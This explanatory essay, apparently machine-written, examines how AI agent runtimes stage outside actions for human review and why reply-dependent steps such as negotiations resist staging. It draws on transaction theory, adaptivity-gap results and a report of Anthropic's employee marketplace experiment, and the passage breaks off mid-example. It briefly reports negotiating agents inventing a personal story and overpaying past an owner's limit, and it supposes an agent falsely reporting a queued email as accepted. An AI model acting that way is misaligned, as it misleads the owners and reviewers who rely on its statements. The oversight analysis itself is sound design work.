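# Agent tasks that cannot be staged because the next step depends on a live reply

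## Staged actions and the replies they cannot supply

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next action and ordinary software, called the runtime, carries it out. The model writes a tool call, such as a request to read a file or send an email. The runtime executes the call and adds the result to the text from which the model picks its next action. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes each step by the context available to the model, the action, and the feedback that the environment returns. A long task chains many of these steps, and each can draw on the feedback from all earlier steps.

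Many agent actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, do more than fetch information, and someone has to repair the damage if the plan behind them was faulty. One safeguard is deferred commit, or staging, in which the runtime holds the agent's outside effects in a queue until a person or program has reviewed them, then releases or discards them. An effect is committed when it becomes durable or visible to someone outside the agent's system.

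Staging an agent's actions in a queue is attractive because a reviewer can judge the actions of a whole task together. This is possible only if the agent can finish its plan without a live reply to any queued action, meaning a response that a person, market, website or physical system gives only after the agent has really acted on it. An agent can easily stage the task of writing a report and emailing it at the end, but it can't stage haggling over a price, because each offer depends on the other side's reply to the last one.

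### How Cordon holds effects back

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) presents a research prototype of deferred commit that wraps around an existing agent runtime. Its motivating case is an agent that has to diagnose a computer outage. The agent reads application logs that contain an API key (a secret password for a service), runs commands to summarize the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a message to the engineers on call. Each call looks routine, but the sequence is harmful because it puts material from a file containing a secret into a message to other people. A check that approves calls one at a time has no record of the connection between the file and the message.

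Cordon groups everything the agent does for one delegated task into a single transaction, a database term for a set of changes that take effect together or not at all. It treats local and outside actions differently.

When the agent writes or deletes a file, the runtime applies the change to a shadow copy of the workspace and leaves the real one unchanged. Later reads use the shadow copy, so the agent sees its own edits. Commands run in a temporary directory that combines a copy of the real files with the agent's pending changes. The agent loses nothing by staging these local actions, because the shadow copy returns what the real workspace would have returned.

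Outside actions wait in an outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results from which the agent derived that content, the state of the permissions, and an idempotency key, which is an identifier that keeps a retry after a crash from sending the same message twice. Outside actions have no equivalent of the shadow copy, so the outbox can hold a message to an engineer but cannot supply the engineer's reply.

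A transaction passes through three phases. In the prepare phase the agent works, its local changes accumulate in the shadow copy and its outside effects accumulate in the outbox. In the validate phase Cordon checks the whole set against rules about secrets, authority and untrusted input, using its record of which result came from which. In the commit phase it moves the approved files into the real workspace and releases the approved messages. If validation fails, it discards the shadow copy and cancels the entries. Chen and colleagues write the condition for commit as

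commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

where T is the transaction, Cₜ combines the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the policy in force at time t, E is the set of outside effects, and W and D are the local writes and deletes. The middle term has a consequence that the paper does not discuss. Every outside effect of the task is still in the outbox when validation ends, so no live reply to any of them can exist before then. Whatever the agent plans during the prepare phase, it plans without those replies.

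Chen and colleagues tested the prototype on 45 risky workflows, made by crossing nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as a secret that leaks through a summary or a cleanup command that deletes far too many files. An unprotected agent committed the harmful effect in all 45. Adapters that imitate existing defences (prompt guards, sandboxes, output filters and others) stopped 14 before commit, missed 26, and caught 5 only after the effect had gone out. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit. In one case the agent read a setup note and ran a helper command that looked harmless but appended data to a file that controls remote login. A tool-level check could examine only the note and the command's name, while Cordon could inspect the write itself in the shadow copy.

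These numbers need careful reading because the same team wrote the workflows and the defence, and the workflows centre on harm spread over several steps, which is exactly what Cordon records. Each imitation defence also faced only the five cases in its own row, so 14 is a pooled count over nine separate defences and does not measure how they would do in combination. The result is decent evidence that reviewing the whole task catches things that reviewing single calls misses, but I would not expect a perfect score on another team's test set.

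The protection adds time when the reviewer approves everything. The mean task time, including the wait for approval, was then 31.35 seconds, compared with 25.55 seconds without Cordon. When the reviewer rejected risky transactions, the mean fell to 23.64 seconds because a rejection cut the run short.

The test did not measure how an agent fares when it needs an answer to something in the outbox. The main score counts interceptions, and a workflow that ends in a block counts as a success. Chen and colleagues also ran two sets of harmless tasks as a check. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agent scored 100% with and without Cordon. On τ-bench, where the agent talks with a simulated customer, it scored 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it. Holding messages should hurt performance in a conversation, so the τ-bench result would be reassuring if Cordon had held the agent's messages.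 The paper counts messages and output to the user among the outside effects, but it does not report whether Cordon held the agent's side of these conversations, or what text the agent received while an effect waited. The agent could hardly have scored 90% if its questions never reached the customer, so presumably the conversation ran live and staging applied to other actions.

### A question in the outbox

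Suppose an office manager asks an agent to arrange a lift engineer's visit and book a parking space for the day. The runtime stages all outside effects.

1. The agent reads the office calendar, which shows Tuesday and Thursday free. Reading changes nothing, so the runtime executes the call at once.
2. The agent writes an email asking the engineer which of the two days suits her.
3. The runtime places the email in the outbox. The engineer receives nothing.
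4. The model cannot continue without some result for its call, so the runtime returns a notice that the email is in the queue.
5. The agent now has to book the parking space, and it has no day to book it for.

The notice in step 4 is a placeholder reply, the "queued" message a staging system gives the agent in place of the real reply to a held action. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) call the placeholder in *Atomix*, a related system, a synthetic acknowledgment. The notice correctly indicates that the email is queued, but it doesn't contain the engineer's answer. She cannot answer an email she has not received, the runtime will not send it until the plan is complete, and the agent cannot complete the plan without her answer.

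Booking the parking space is a reply-dependent step, meaning the agent cannot choose it well until it has the live reply to an earlier step. One can recognize such steps by listing the plausible replies and the best next action after each. If that action is always the same, the placeholder does no harm. But if "Tuesday" and "Thursday" lead to different bookings, the agent cannot tell from the placeholder which one to make, and it has only three options.

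The agent can stop after queuing one email with its question for the engineer. A person reviews the email, the runtime sends it, and the agent starts again with a fresh queue once the engineer answers. This works, but a task with ten successive questions needs ten reviews, and each covers little more than a single-call approval, which staging was meant to improve on.

While its email asking an engineer which day suits her is still queued, the agent can guess the answer and book the space for Tuesday, which makes the plan look finished. Cordon's rules would not catch the mistake, because a wrong assumption about the engineer's diary leaks no secret and exceeds no authority. On commit, the runtime would send the email along with a firm booking for Tuesday. The model could also misread "queued" as "sent", or even as the engineer's consent, and tell the office manager that she is coming on Tuesday.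 A reviewer who trusted that summary would approve the batch.

Alternatively, someone can release the email before the rest. Cordon already has most of what this requires, since its approvals can cover one action, one destination and one window of time. A check for leaked secrets works on a single message as well as on a full queue, because the record of where a message came from links the email to whatever the agent had read before writing it. But nobody can inspect the steps that will follow the engineer's answer, because the agent has not planned them, and nobody can discard the task as a whole once she has read the email.

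### Irreversible is not the same as reply-dependent

Designers of agent runtimes tend to sort actions by how well a later action can undo them. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host* (Jia, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites a theory that grades every action as idempotent (harmless to repeat), reversible, compensable or irreversible. Cordon similarly separates local changes it can roll back from outside effects it must delay. Neither scheme records whether the agent needs a reply, which is a separate question from whether the action can be undone.

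Suppose an agent books a trip and finishes by emailing the traveller to confirm the details. The email is irreversible once sent, but it is easy to stage. No later step depends on a reply, so it can sit in the outbox for an hour while somebody checks it. A seat hold is hard to stage, even though the airline will cancel it on request, because the agent needs the airline's reply at once to learn whether there is a seat and on which flight. If the agent got a placeholder instead, it would go on to choose a hotel for dates on which the traveller may be unable to arrive.

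| | The next step does not need the live reply | The next step needs the live reply |
|---|---|---|
| **A later action can reverse the effect** | Saving a repair note to a shared folder | Placing a cancellable hold on a seat |
| **No later action can fully reverse it** | Sending a closing email that confirms a finished booking | Emailing an engineer to ask which day suits her |

The runtime can place the seat hold live and cancel it later if the review goes badly, which is how Mohammadi and colleagues treat reservations. This gets the agent a real answer, though cancelling may incur a fee and other customers cannot buy the seat in the meantime. The runtime can hold the closing email until after the review. Neither approach works for the question to the engineer, because the agent gets no answer while the message is held and the runtime cannot recall it once it is sent.

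A runtime that holds back every irreversible effect and executes every reversible one therefore handles three of the four cells correctly. Cordon's stricter rule puts every outside action in the outbox, so it would also block the seat hold.

### The same problem in older systems

Database engineers faced the easier half of this problem decades ago. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorts the actions inside a transaction into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a scratch file, need no undoing. Protected actions, such as updating a database record, can and must be undone if the transaction fails. Real actions cannot be undone, and Gray's examples were cash dispensers and airplane wings. Lindsay, in *Jim Gray at IBM* (2008), adds that one can at least compensate for a real action, and for a fired missile suggests "debit quantity on hand and send apologies".

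Gray's rule was that the system must defer real actions until commit. It logs a description of each action and carries out the action only after the transaction has succeeded. Sequence numbers keep a restart from repeating the action. Cordon's outbox has recognizably the same design, including its idempotency keys. Deferral works well for a cash withdrawal, because the bank's program can check the balance and record the debit before the machine dispenses any notes.

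Gray also described a case that his model could not handle, in which a travel agent negotiates with airlines, car rental firms and hotels, receives the tickets, and bills the customer. He wrote that the transaction concept "crumbles" here. Each company treats its dealing with the travel agent as a finished transaction, so the agent cannot abort it and can only run another transaction to cancel it. Gray proposed treating such dealings as a fourth kind of action, which outsiders can see before the larger transaction commits and which can be compensated for afterwards. He was worried about undoing actions and about transactions that last for weeks, rather than about missing replies. Still, the seat hold belongs to his fourth kind. He kept that kind separate from real actions, which a system can defer but not undo.

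A second version of the problem arises in crash recovery. Programs that run across several machines periodically save their state as checkpoints, so that they can resume from one after a crash. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, divides the recovery methods into those that rely only on checkpoints and those that also keep logs. With either kind, a printer or a human reader cannot go back along with the program. Before the program sends anything to the outside world, the system therefore has to make sure that no crash will force the program back to a point before the sending. Engineers call this the output commit problem, and solving it usually delays the output.

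In crash recovery, output commit holds a message only until the system has saved enough to reconstruct the state behind it. The message then goes out, the reply comes back and the program carries on. Deferred commit over a whole task holds the message until the reviewer has the complete plan, so an agent that needs the reply to complete the plan is stuck. Releasing the engineer's email early amounts to going back to output commit's weaker requirement.

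The trap itself appears in work on transactional memory. This is a technique for programs with several threads of execution, in which a programmer marks a block of code as atomic. All of the block's changes to shared memory take effect together or none do, and the system may abandon the block halfway and run it again. Printing from inside such a block is awkward, because a second run would print twice. The usual answer is to store the output and print it at commit. According to *I/O Operations Within Transactions*, an undated post on the subject, this works well for ordinary streams and for disk storage but fails for common networking operations. A companion post, *Remote Procedure Call (RPC) Within Transactions*, gives the reason in five lines of code, in which a program asks another machine for a number and uses it:

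```
begin_trans();
rpc_request();
i = rpc_response();
a[i]++;
end_trans();
```

If the system stores the request until commit, the other machine never receives it and never returns `i`. Without `i`, the system cannot tell which entry of the array `a` the block will change, so it cannot tell whether the block conflicts with another thread, and so it cannot commit. The agent is in the same situation, with a lift engineer in place of the other machine and a parking space in place of the array entry.

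The problem is clearest when the reply must come from a person. In *SimonPJ and Tim Harris explain STM*, a mailing-list discussion, Harris (2006) described libraries that hold a block's output until it commits and restore any input it consumed if it aborts. He argued that printing a question and waiting for the user's answer "does not make sense in an atomic block", because the user must see the question to respond, and an atomic block hides everything until it ends. In the same discussion, Benjamin Franksen had proposed passing output through a queue to a separate task that prints it after commit, but he could not see how to extend the idea to input.

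*Implementing and Exploiting Inevitability in Software Transactional Memory* (Spear, Silverman and colleagues, 2008) describes a way to let such a block proceed. The paper gives interactive input, read after the program has written a prompt, as a case that generally calls for an "inevitable" transaction, which is guaranteed never to abort. The transaction first runs as usual. When it reaches the prompt, it requests inevitable status, and the system checks that everything it has read so far is still valid. If the check fails, the transaction starts over before any prompt has been shown. If the check succeeds, the prompt goes out, and other transactions must then give way to this one. Only one transaction at a time can have this status, unless the system knows in advance what data each transaction will touch.

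An agent runtime could copy the procedure by validating the work up to the question, sending the question, and giving up the option of discarding the task. But this tradeoff is worse for the agent's owner than for the programmer, because an inevitable transaction continues with code that somebody wrote and could read beforehand, while the agent's next steps do not exist until the engineer answers.

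## What a plan fixed in advance can lose

A runtime that stages every outside effect forces the agent to write a fixed plan, a list of actions chosen before any reply arrives. An agent acting live can instead follow an adaptive policy, a rule that chooses each action based on the replies so far. The best adaptive policy does at least as well as the best fixed plan, because a fixed plan is just an adaptive policy that doesn't use the replies. Its advantage varies enormously from task to task.

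Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, measure the difference with a ratio they call the adaptivity gap. For one instance I of a problem, ADAPT(I) is the expected value of the best adaptive policy and NONADAPT(I) is the expected value of the best fixed plan. The gap for a whole class of problems is the worst case over its instances:

adaptivity gap = sup_I ADAPT(I) / NONADAPT(I)

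A gap of 1 means that a fixed plan loses nothing. A gap of 2 means that a fixed plan collects about half as much as an adaptive policy in the worst case. The gap assumes that both are planned perfectly with known odds, so an agent that guesses after a placeholder reply can lose more than the gap suggests.

### A note in a box

Suppose there are 100 closed boxes. A prize is equally likely to be in any of boxes 2 to 100, and box 1 contains a note giving the number of the prize box. A searcher may open two boxes. An adaptive searcher opens box 1, reads the note, then opens the prize box, and always wins.

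A searcher with a fixed list who also starts with box 1 wins once in 99 tries, 99 times less often than one who can act on the note, because they chose the second box before reading it. The best fixed list skips the note and opens two of the other boxes. It wins twice in 99 tries, so the adaptivity gap for this instance is 49.5. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (Asadpour and Nazerzadeh, 2009) gives a general version with n possible prize locations, where the gap is at least n/2 and so grows without limit as n increases.

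Opening box 1 is a probe, an action taken at least partly to learn from the reply. Here learning is its only purpose, so the best fixed plan leaves it out. The email asking the lift engineer which day suits her is equally unhelpful if the runtime sends it together with the parking booking, because her reply comes too late to guide the booking. With two equally likely days and money for one space, the adaptive agent is always right and the staged agent is right half the time, a ratio of 2. With ten equally likely days, the ratio would be 10.

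For some tasks the ratio has no meaning, because no fixed plan could work. Dean and colleagues point out that many problems are adaptive by nature, since the planner must react to what it learns to reach a valid solution. If booking a parking space requires the registration number of the engineer's van, and only she knows it, the agent cannot prepare a valid booking until she replies.

### Problems with a small gap

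In the stochastic knapsack problem, a planner has items with known values and random sizes, and knows the odds of each size. The planner places items one at a time in a knapsack of capacity 1 and learns an item's size only by placing it. The first item that doesn't fit earns nothing and ends the process. The same mathematics describes a machine that must run jobs of known value and unknown duration before a deadline.

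Dean and colleagues give an example with a knapsack of capacity 1 and three items, each worth 1. Item 1 has size 0.2 or 0.6 with equal odds, item 2 always has size 0.8, and item 3 has size 0.4 or 0.9 with equal odds. The best fixed order earns 1.5 on average. The adaptive policy places item 1 first and chooses the next item based on the size of item 1. If that size is 0.2, the policy places item 2, which fits exactly. If it is 0.6, item 2 cannot fit, so the policy places item 3, which has an even chance of fitting. This policy earns 1.75 on average, so using the reply increases the average by a factor of 7/6.

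They also prove that the factor never exceeds 4. The proof counts any item size above 1 as 1. The sizes of the items a policy tries then add up to at most 2, because the knapsack holds 1 and the item that overflows it adds at most 1 more. Since the policy has to choose each item before seeing its size, the expected sizes of the items it tries also add up to at most 2 on average. This limits the value that any policy can collect. A simple fixed plan, which either places one very valuable item alone or ranks all items by expected value per unit of expected size, achieves at least a quarter of that limit.

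At the upper bound of 4, a fixed plan would earn only a quarter of what was possible, but the known examples are much milder. *Stochastic Knapsack* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) recently raised the worst known ratio from 1.25 to 1.37, so the true worst-case ratio is between 1.37 and 4.

The bound depends on what happens when the knapsack overflows. Barak and Talgam-Cohen mainly study a harsher version in which an overflow forfeits everything collected so far, like a drone that loses all its samples when its battery dies mid-flight. In that version the gap is between 2 and 8.47, and checking the knapsack once partway through can improve on the best fixed plan by as much as 69%.

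Dean and colleagues also exclude cancelling, with good reason, since it can greatly increase the number of jobs a planner finishes. With 100 jobs, each equally likely to take no time or slightly longer than the whole deadline, a planner who cannot cancel finishes one on average, because the first long job uses up all the time. A planner who can cancel any job that doesn't finish immediately completes about 50. An agent can often cancel what it has started, as with the airline seat hold, and in those cases a live reply is worth more than the knapsack bound implies.

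Asadpour and Nazerzadeh prove a tighter bound for a broad class of problems called stochastic monotone submodular maximization. "Submodular" means that an item adds less value the more the planner already has, and "monotone" means that an extra item never reduces the value. The planner's choices must also satisfy a matroid constraint, such as "at most k items" or "at most one from each group". Under these conditions, with independent outcomes, the gap is exactly e/(e−1), about 1.58, so the best fixed plan always achieves at least 63% of the value of the best adaptive policy. A later paper on the same problem, *Discrete Stochastic Submodular Maximization* (2015), notes that this result uses a stronger definition of monotonicity than usual, which also requires that the value never fall when an item turns out better.

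Their worst case is like a round of telephone calls. Suppose an agent wants to reach ten offices, can make 100 calls, and has a one-in-ten chance of an answer each time. The best fixed plan is to call each office ten times, which reaches about 6.5 offices on average and wastes calls on offices that have already answered. An agent that learns the outcome of each call can phone one office until somebody answers, then move to the next, and reach about 8.8 on average. With m offices, m² calls and a 1/m chance of an answer, the fixed plan's share falls towards 63% as m grows, while the adaptive agent reaches nearly all of them.

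### What keeps the loss small

Independence is much of the reason the loss is limited in both problems. The planner can't use the size of one knapsack item to predict the size of the next, or an answer from one office to predict whether another will pick up. The planner learns how much room or how many offices remain, which is useful, but never which of the untried options is the good one. In the box example, the searcher learns exactly that from the note in box 1. That example lacks only independence. It satisfies the other conditions because its value is the sum of what the searcher finds and its limit is "at most two".

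Diminishing returns help a fixed plan because they make hedging worthwhile. The fixed plan for the telephone calls spreads its effort over all ten offices, and a failure at one does not spoil a success at another. A trip that needs both a flight and a hotel on matching dates is different, because the hotel booking is worth nothing if the flight can't be booked. A plan that secures only half of the pieces therefore gets less than half of the value.

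But independent outcomes alone do not limit how much a fixed plan can lose. *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026) considers a planner who tests independent items under rules about which ones it may test together and which it may keep. If the only requirement on these rules is that every part of an allowed set is also allowed, the gap between fixed and adaptive plans can grow without limit as the number of items, n, increases, at least as fast as the slowly growing function (log n / log log n)².

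Asadpour and Nazerzadeh show that the gap between an adaptive agent and a fixed plan becomes unbounded once every try has a cost, even when the outcomes are independent. To put numbers on their example, suppose a prize is worth £100, each try has a 10% chance of winning it, and each try costs £9.48. A fixed plan has to pay for every try on its list, including those after a win. Its best option is a single try, with an expected profit of 52 pence. An adaptive agent tries until it wins, which earns £5.20 on average, ten times as much. With a 1% chance and a suitable price per try, the ratio would be about a hundred.

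This matters for real agents because their attempts usually have some downside. A booking may carry a fee, and a person has less patience with the tenth message about a parking space than with the first. The 63% guarantee is therefore a poor guide to how much would be lost by staging such tasks, even if the replies are independent.

### Staging a plan with branches

A designer might object that the agent could stage a plan that says what to do after each possible reply, rather than a bare list. The reviewer could then approve the whole plan before the agent sends the first message.

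In *Conformant Graphplan*, Smith and Weld (1998) define conformant planning as the search for a plan without conditional branches that succeeds in every allowed situation. Contingency planning produces plans with branches, usually called contingent plans, and the agent chooses which branch to execute based on what it observes along the way.

In one example of a conformant plan, there are two packages, one of which contains a bomb. Dunking the bomb in a toilet disarms it, so dunking both packages works without anyone knowing which one contains it. The plan fails if the first dunk clogs the toilet, since the bomb may be in the second package. A staged agent could do something similar for the lift engineer by booking a parking space on both Tuesday and Thursday. That is a good plan if a spare space is cheap, but it is impossible if the car park allows only one booking per visitor.

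With a contingent plan, the agent would need only one space. *Conditional planning*, a chapter of university notes, describes such a plan as a mapping from the observations made so far to the next action. In a lecture example by Lascarides, a robot has to make a table and a chair the same colour. It looks at both and does nothing if they match. Otherwise it opens two cans of paint and looks inside. If the paint in either can matches one piece of furniture, the robot uses it to paint the other piece. If neither can matches, it paints both pieces from the same can. A reviewer can read the whole plan in a few lines. The plan for the engineer's visit is even shorter. The agent books Tuesday or Thursday, whichever she says, and stops if she says neither.

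Nested conditions form a tree, however, and trees grow quickly. Suppose that each message from an agent can bring one of five replies: yes, no, a counter-offer, a question or silence. After six turns there are

5⁶ = 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 15,625

possible paths. The agent would have to write 3,906 messages in advance, one to open the exchange and one for each way the first five turns could go. A reviewer who spent a minute on every path would need about 260 hours. Even this count is generous to staging, because people do not choose from a menu of five replies. A counter-offer contains a price, and each price might call for a different response.

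Researchers have made some progress in generating large trees. Muise, Belle and McIlraith (2014) describe earlier work that favoured planning during execution because complete contingent plans are often too large to generate, and they present a planner that generates them beforehand. This is useful when a machine will execute the plan and nobody has to read it, but it doesn't reduce the work of a person who must approve 15,625 paths.

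### Approving a rule instead of a tree

Some policies that can be stated in one sentence become huge when written out as decision trees. Dean and colleagues construct a knapsack with a large whole-number capacity and two types of item, type A with mostly odd sizes and type B with mostly even ones. The best policy is to place a type A item when the remaining capacity is odd and a type B item when it is even, as long as the right type is available. As a tree, this policy has at least (n choose n/2) endings for n items, so at least 184,756 for 20 items.

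The rule is short because it depends only on the remaining items and capacity, not on the sequence of sizes that came before. The instruction to phone each office until somebody answers is short for the same reason. A plan for a negotiation is harder to reduce to a short rule, because a counterparty (the person, firm or agent on the other side of an exchange) may reveal something in the second message that changes the meaning of the fifth.

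Diminishing returns can also justify a simple rule. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, study a greedy rule that always picks the item with the largest expected gain given the observations so far. If an item's expected gain never rises as observations accumulate, and extra items never hurt on average, the rule's expected total gain is at least 63% of that of the best adaptive policy with the same number of picks. Outcomes don't have to be independent.

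The box example does not meet the condition. Opening box 57 wins with probability 1/99 before the searcher reads the note, and with probability 1 if the note says "57". A searcher following the greedy rule would never read the note, because it has no value of its own. They would open prize boxes from the start and do no better than the best fixed list. Golovin and Krause show that without such a condition, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to come anywhere near the best policy in general.

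A policy that can only stop early or skip items is a useful middle ground between a fixed list and an unrestricted policy. *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (2025) adds a cost to each knapsack item, which makes the gap between fixed and adaptive plans unbounded, and expresses its size in terms of a return-on-investment parameter α. A fixed plan can lose a factor of order α. A policy that only decides when to stop can lose a factor of order √α, while one that can skip items loses only a constant factor. If α is 100, the first two losses are of order 100 and 10. A stop-or-skip rule suits staging because a reviewer can read in advance every action the agent might take, and the live replies only determine which of those actions are left out.

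Once a rule can do more than that, approving it is quite different from approving a queue. Cordon can check the actual messages in its outbox, but a reviewer of a rule has to imagine both the replies and the messages the rule will produce. The rule also needs a way to sort each reply into one of its cases. Anyone can measure remaining capacity, but if the engineer writes "Thursday might be tricky", the model has to decide whether that means no, and it will do so after the review is over.

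Counterparties add a further difficulty because their replies can depend on the agent's rule, whereas the size of a knapsack item doesn't depend on the planner's policy. If a reviewer approves "raise the offer by £50 after each refusal, up to £1,000", every offer will be within the budget, but a seller who notices the pattern can keep refusing until the agent offers £1,000. A firm price prevents this, though it may lose a deal that a little haggling would have saved.

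## Negotiation: Anthropic's employee marketplace

In a negotiation, nearly every message after the first depends on the other side's reply. *Project Deal* is an unusually detailed record of AI agents bargaining over real goods. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the experiment among its staff for a week in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026.

Sixty-nine employees in the San Francisco office took part. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agent's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before anything else. Each agent had $100 to spend. Afterwards each employee received a gift card for $100, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

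The agents met in a company Slack channel. Software picked agents at random and let each one post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Once bargaining began, employees could not step in, and the agents did not ask them to approve deals. In the one market where the deals were real, the agents listed more than 500 items and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

### Live promises, deferred exchange

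Anthropic ran four markets side by side with the same people, goods and instructions. The employees answered a survey about the results of all four before they learned which one was real. They then brought in their goods and swapped them.

Nothing changed hands until after the bargaining, and the company discarded three of the four markets, with 596 deals in them. But when one agent made an offer, another agent replied live, and the two could continue from there. With placeholder replies, the agents could have posted their listings and done little else.

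Anthropic could easily discard 596 deals because it ran both sides of every deal. But when an agent bargains with an outside seller, she may turn other buyers away once she has accepted an offer, and the agent's owner cannot then drop the deal without breaking a promise to her.

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well, but it had only a short interview to go on, and he had no chance to correct it. He would have caught the mistake immediately if the agent had asked him to review the purchase before accepting.

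An agent could have asked its owner to approve a deal without staging the whole negotiation. It can bargain live and hold back only its acceptance, because by then it has the replies it needs. However, the seller may find another buyer while the owner decides. Anthropic notes that running the market without human involvement does not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents.

### The folding bike, offer by offer

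An employee named Rowan had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent announced to the whole market that it wanted a bike of any kind and had "up to $100" to spend. Sellers could now see that the buyer was eager and not fussy, and they knew its limit. A seller who would have taken $40 had reason to try for $90. Every participant started with $100, so sellers could easily have guessed the budget, but the post also showed them that this buyer might spend all of it on one bike. Deleting the post later would not have helped, because other agents could already have read it.

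An agent acting for an employee named Celine replied, offering a folding bike for around $75, with the price open to discussion. The bike was about ten years old and needed some repair. Rowan's agent now had the bike's rough condition and a negotiable price to work from.

Rowan's agent then offered $55, citing the tyres and a faulty latch. The reply would show whether the seller would go below $75 and by how much. The offer also revealed to Celine's agent that the buyer would pay at least $55, and in the same message Rowan's agent conceded that $75 was fair for a bike in good shape. Rowan's agent described $55 as meeting in the middle, which is odd because $55 is halfway between $75 and $35, and nobody had offered $35.

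Celine's agent proposed splitting the difference at $65, and Rowan's agent accepted at once. Neither agent found out whether the other side would have gone further, Celine down to $60 or Rowan up to $75.

Rowan's agent sent three messages in this exchange, and it could not have written the second or third without the reply before it. If Rowan had reviewed each message, the deal for one second-hand bike would have required three approvals. The average participant was a party to 5.4 deals in the real market, so at three messages per deal, each person would have faced about 16 approvals, not counting negotiations that ended without a deal.

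A narrower check could have stopped the worst disclosure. A runtime that tracks the sources of each message, as Cordon does, could treat an owner's spending limit as a secret and hold any message that reveals it. This check would be less effective when a series of rising offers gradually reveals the limit.

Bargainers who never risk a refusal may also miss out on gains. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), a study published through Google DeepMind, compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents in bargaining games. The Bayesian agents, which keep probabilities for things they do not know and update them as evidence arrives, made the largest gains with aggressive proposals that other players often rejected. The language models were more conservative. This fits the idea of making offers to learn from the replies, but aggressive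 offers also bring larger gains when accepted, and the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from learning.

### Rehearsing in a parallel market

A designer might try to supply the missing replies by having the agent bargain with a simulated counterparty. The owner would review the result, and the runtime would then make the approved offer to the real counterparty. The parallel markets test this idea under favorable conditions, because they all had the same owners, goods and instructions. A simulated stranger would rarely resemble the real one as closely as these markets resembled each other.

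Celine's agent sold the same bike to Rowan for $65 in one market and $38 in another. If Rowan had seen the $38 sale first and approved a single offer of $38, Celine's agent might well have refused it in the $65 market, where it had asked for $75 and came down by only $10. If Celine had approved a sale at $38 in that market, she would have given up $27. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 in one market, where the seller's agent asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up. In another, the agent asked for $40 and sold it for $35.

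Part of the difference probably came from the models. Celine's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, for the $65 sale and Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, for the $38 sale. But one pair of prices is not enough to separate the model's effect from luck, such as the random order in which agents took their turns.

To separate them, Anthropic used Opus for everyone in two of the markets. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Haiku. Anthropic could then compare results for the same person, or the same item, under different models.

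| Outcome | Estimated effect of using Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Sale price, for 44 items that each model sold once | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Sale price when Opus sells, from all 782 deals | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Sale price when Opus buys, from all 782 deals | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

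The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. By the usual cut-off of 0.05, the extra deals and better prices are unlikely to be due to chance, but the higher probability of a sale could be. The estimate for deals barely changes, to 2.11, after adjusting for general differences between the two mixed markets.

These average differences of a few dollars matter when the median price is $12, but they are far smaller than the $27 difference for the bike, which is not typical. The price estimates may also overstate bargaining skill, because the agents chose their own trading partners. Anthropic notes that Opus agents may simply have found better opportunities.

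Rehearsal would often have been wrong about whether an item sold at all. Only 161 items sold at least twice across the four markets. If no item sold twice within the same market, those items account for at most 4 × 161 = 644 of the 782 deals, so at least 138 deals were for items that sold in only one market. Some of this may again be due to the models, but a reviewer who approved a rehearsed deal could easily have approved one that would never happen.

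Owners reviewing the finished deals might have rejected a duplicate snowboard but missed a bad price, such as the $38 bike sale. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 was even-handed, and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people whom Opus represented in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

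Participants settled some things in interviews before the bargaining, including their asking prices. Telling an agent to be aggressive had no statistically significant effect on whether its items sold or on what it paid as a buyer. Sellers who gave that instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices.

A price limit in the prompt can also fail. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone on behalf of someone who hoped to spend $500. A limit is more reliable if the runtime checks the price in each binding message before sending it.

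Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot with a self-selected group and did not make the market especially competitive. Participants were trading with colleagues, and one asked his agent to be nice because he did not want to look like a haggler. Even in this friendly setting, an agent arranging a day out with someone's dog invented a story about moving into a new home. Anthropic treats such inventions as a warning about using these systems outside an experiment without further safeguards.

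### When a firm price beats haggling

The adaptivity gap does not account for how a counterparty reacts to the agent's policy. If buyers know that a seller drops her price after a refusal, they have a reason to refuse.

Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, analyse a seller who meets buyers one at a time and does not know what each would pay. They prove that, under certain conditions, she does best with a single take-it-or-leave-it price. Haggling would let her charge eager buyers more and still sell to reluctant ones at a lower price, but under these conditions that gain is always smaller than the loss from buyers who turn down the high price to wait for the low one.

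Suppose Celine has only one potential buyer, the bike is worthless to her if she keeps it, and the most the buyer would pay is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If she holds firm at $50, she sells the bike half the time and earns $25 on average. She might instead ask for $60 and drop to $40 if the buyer refuses.

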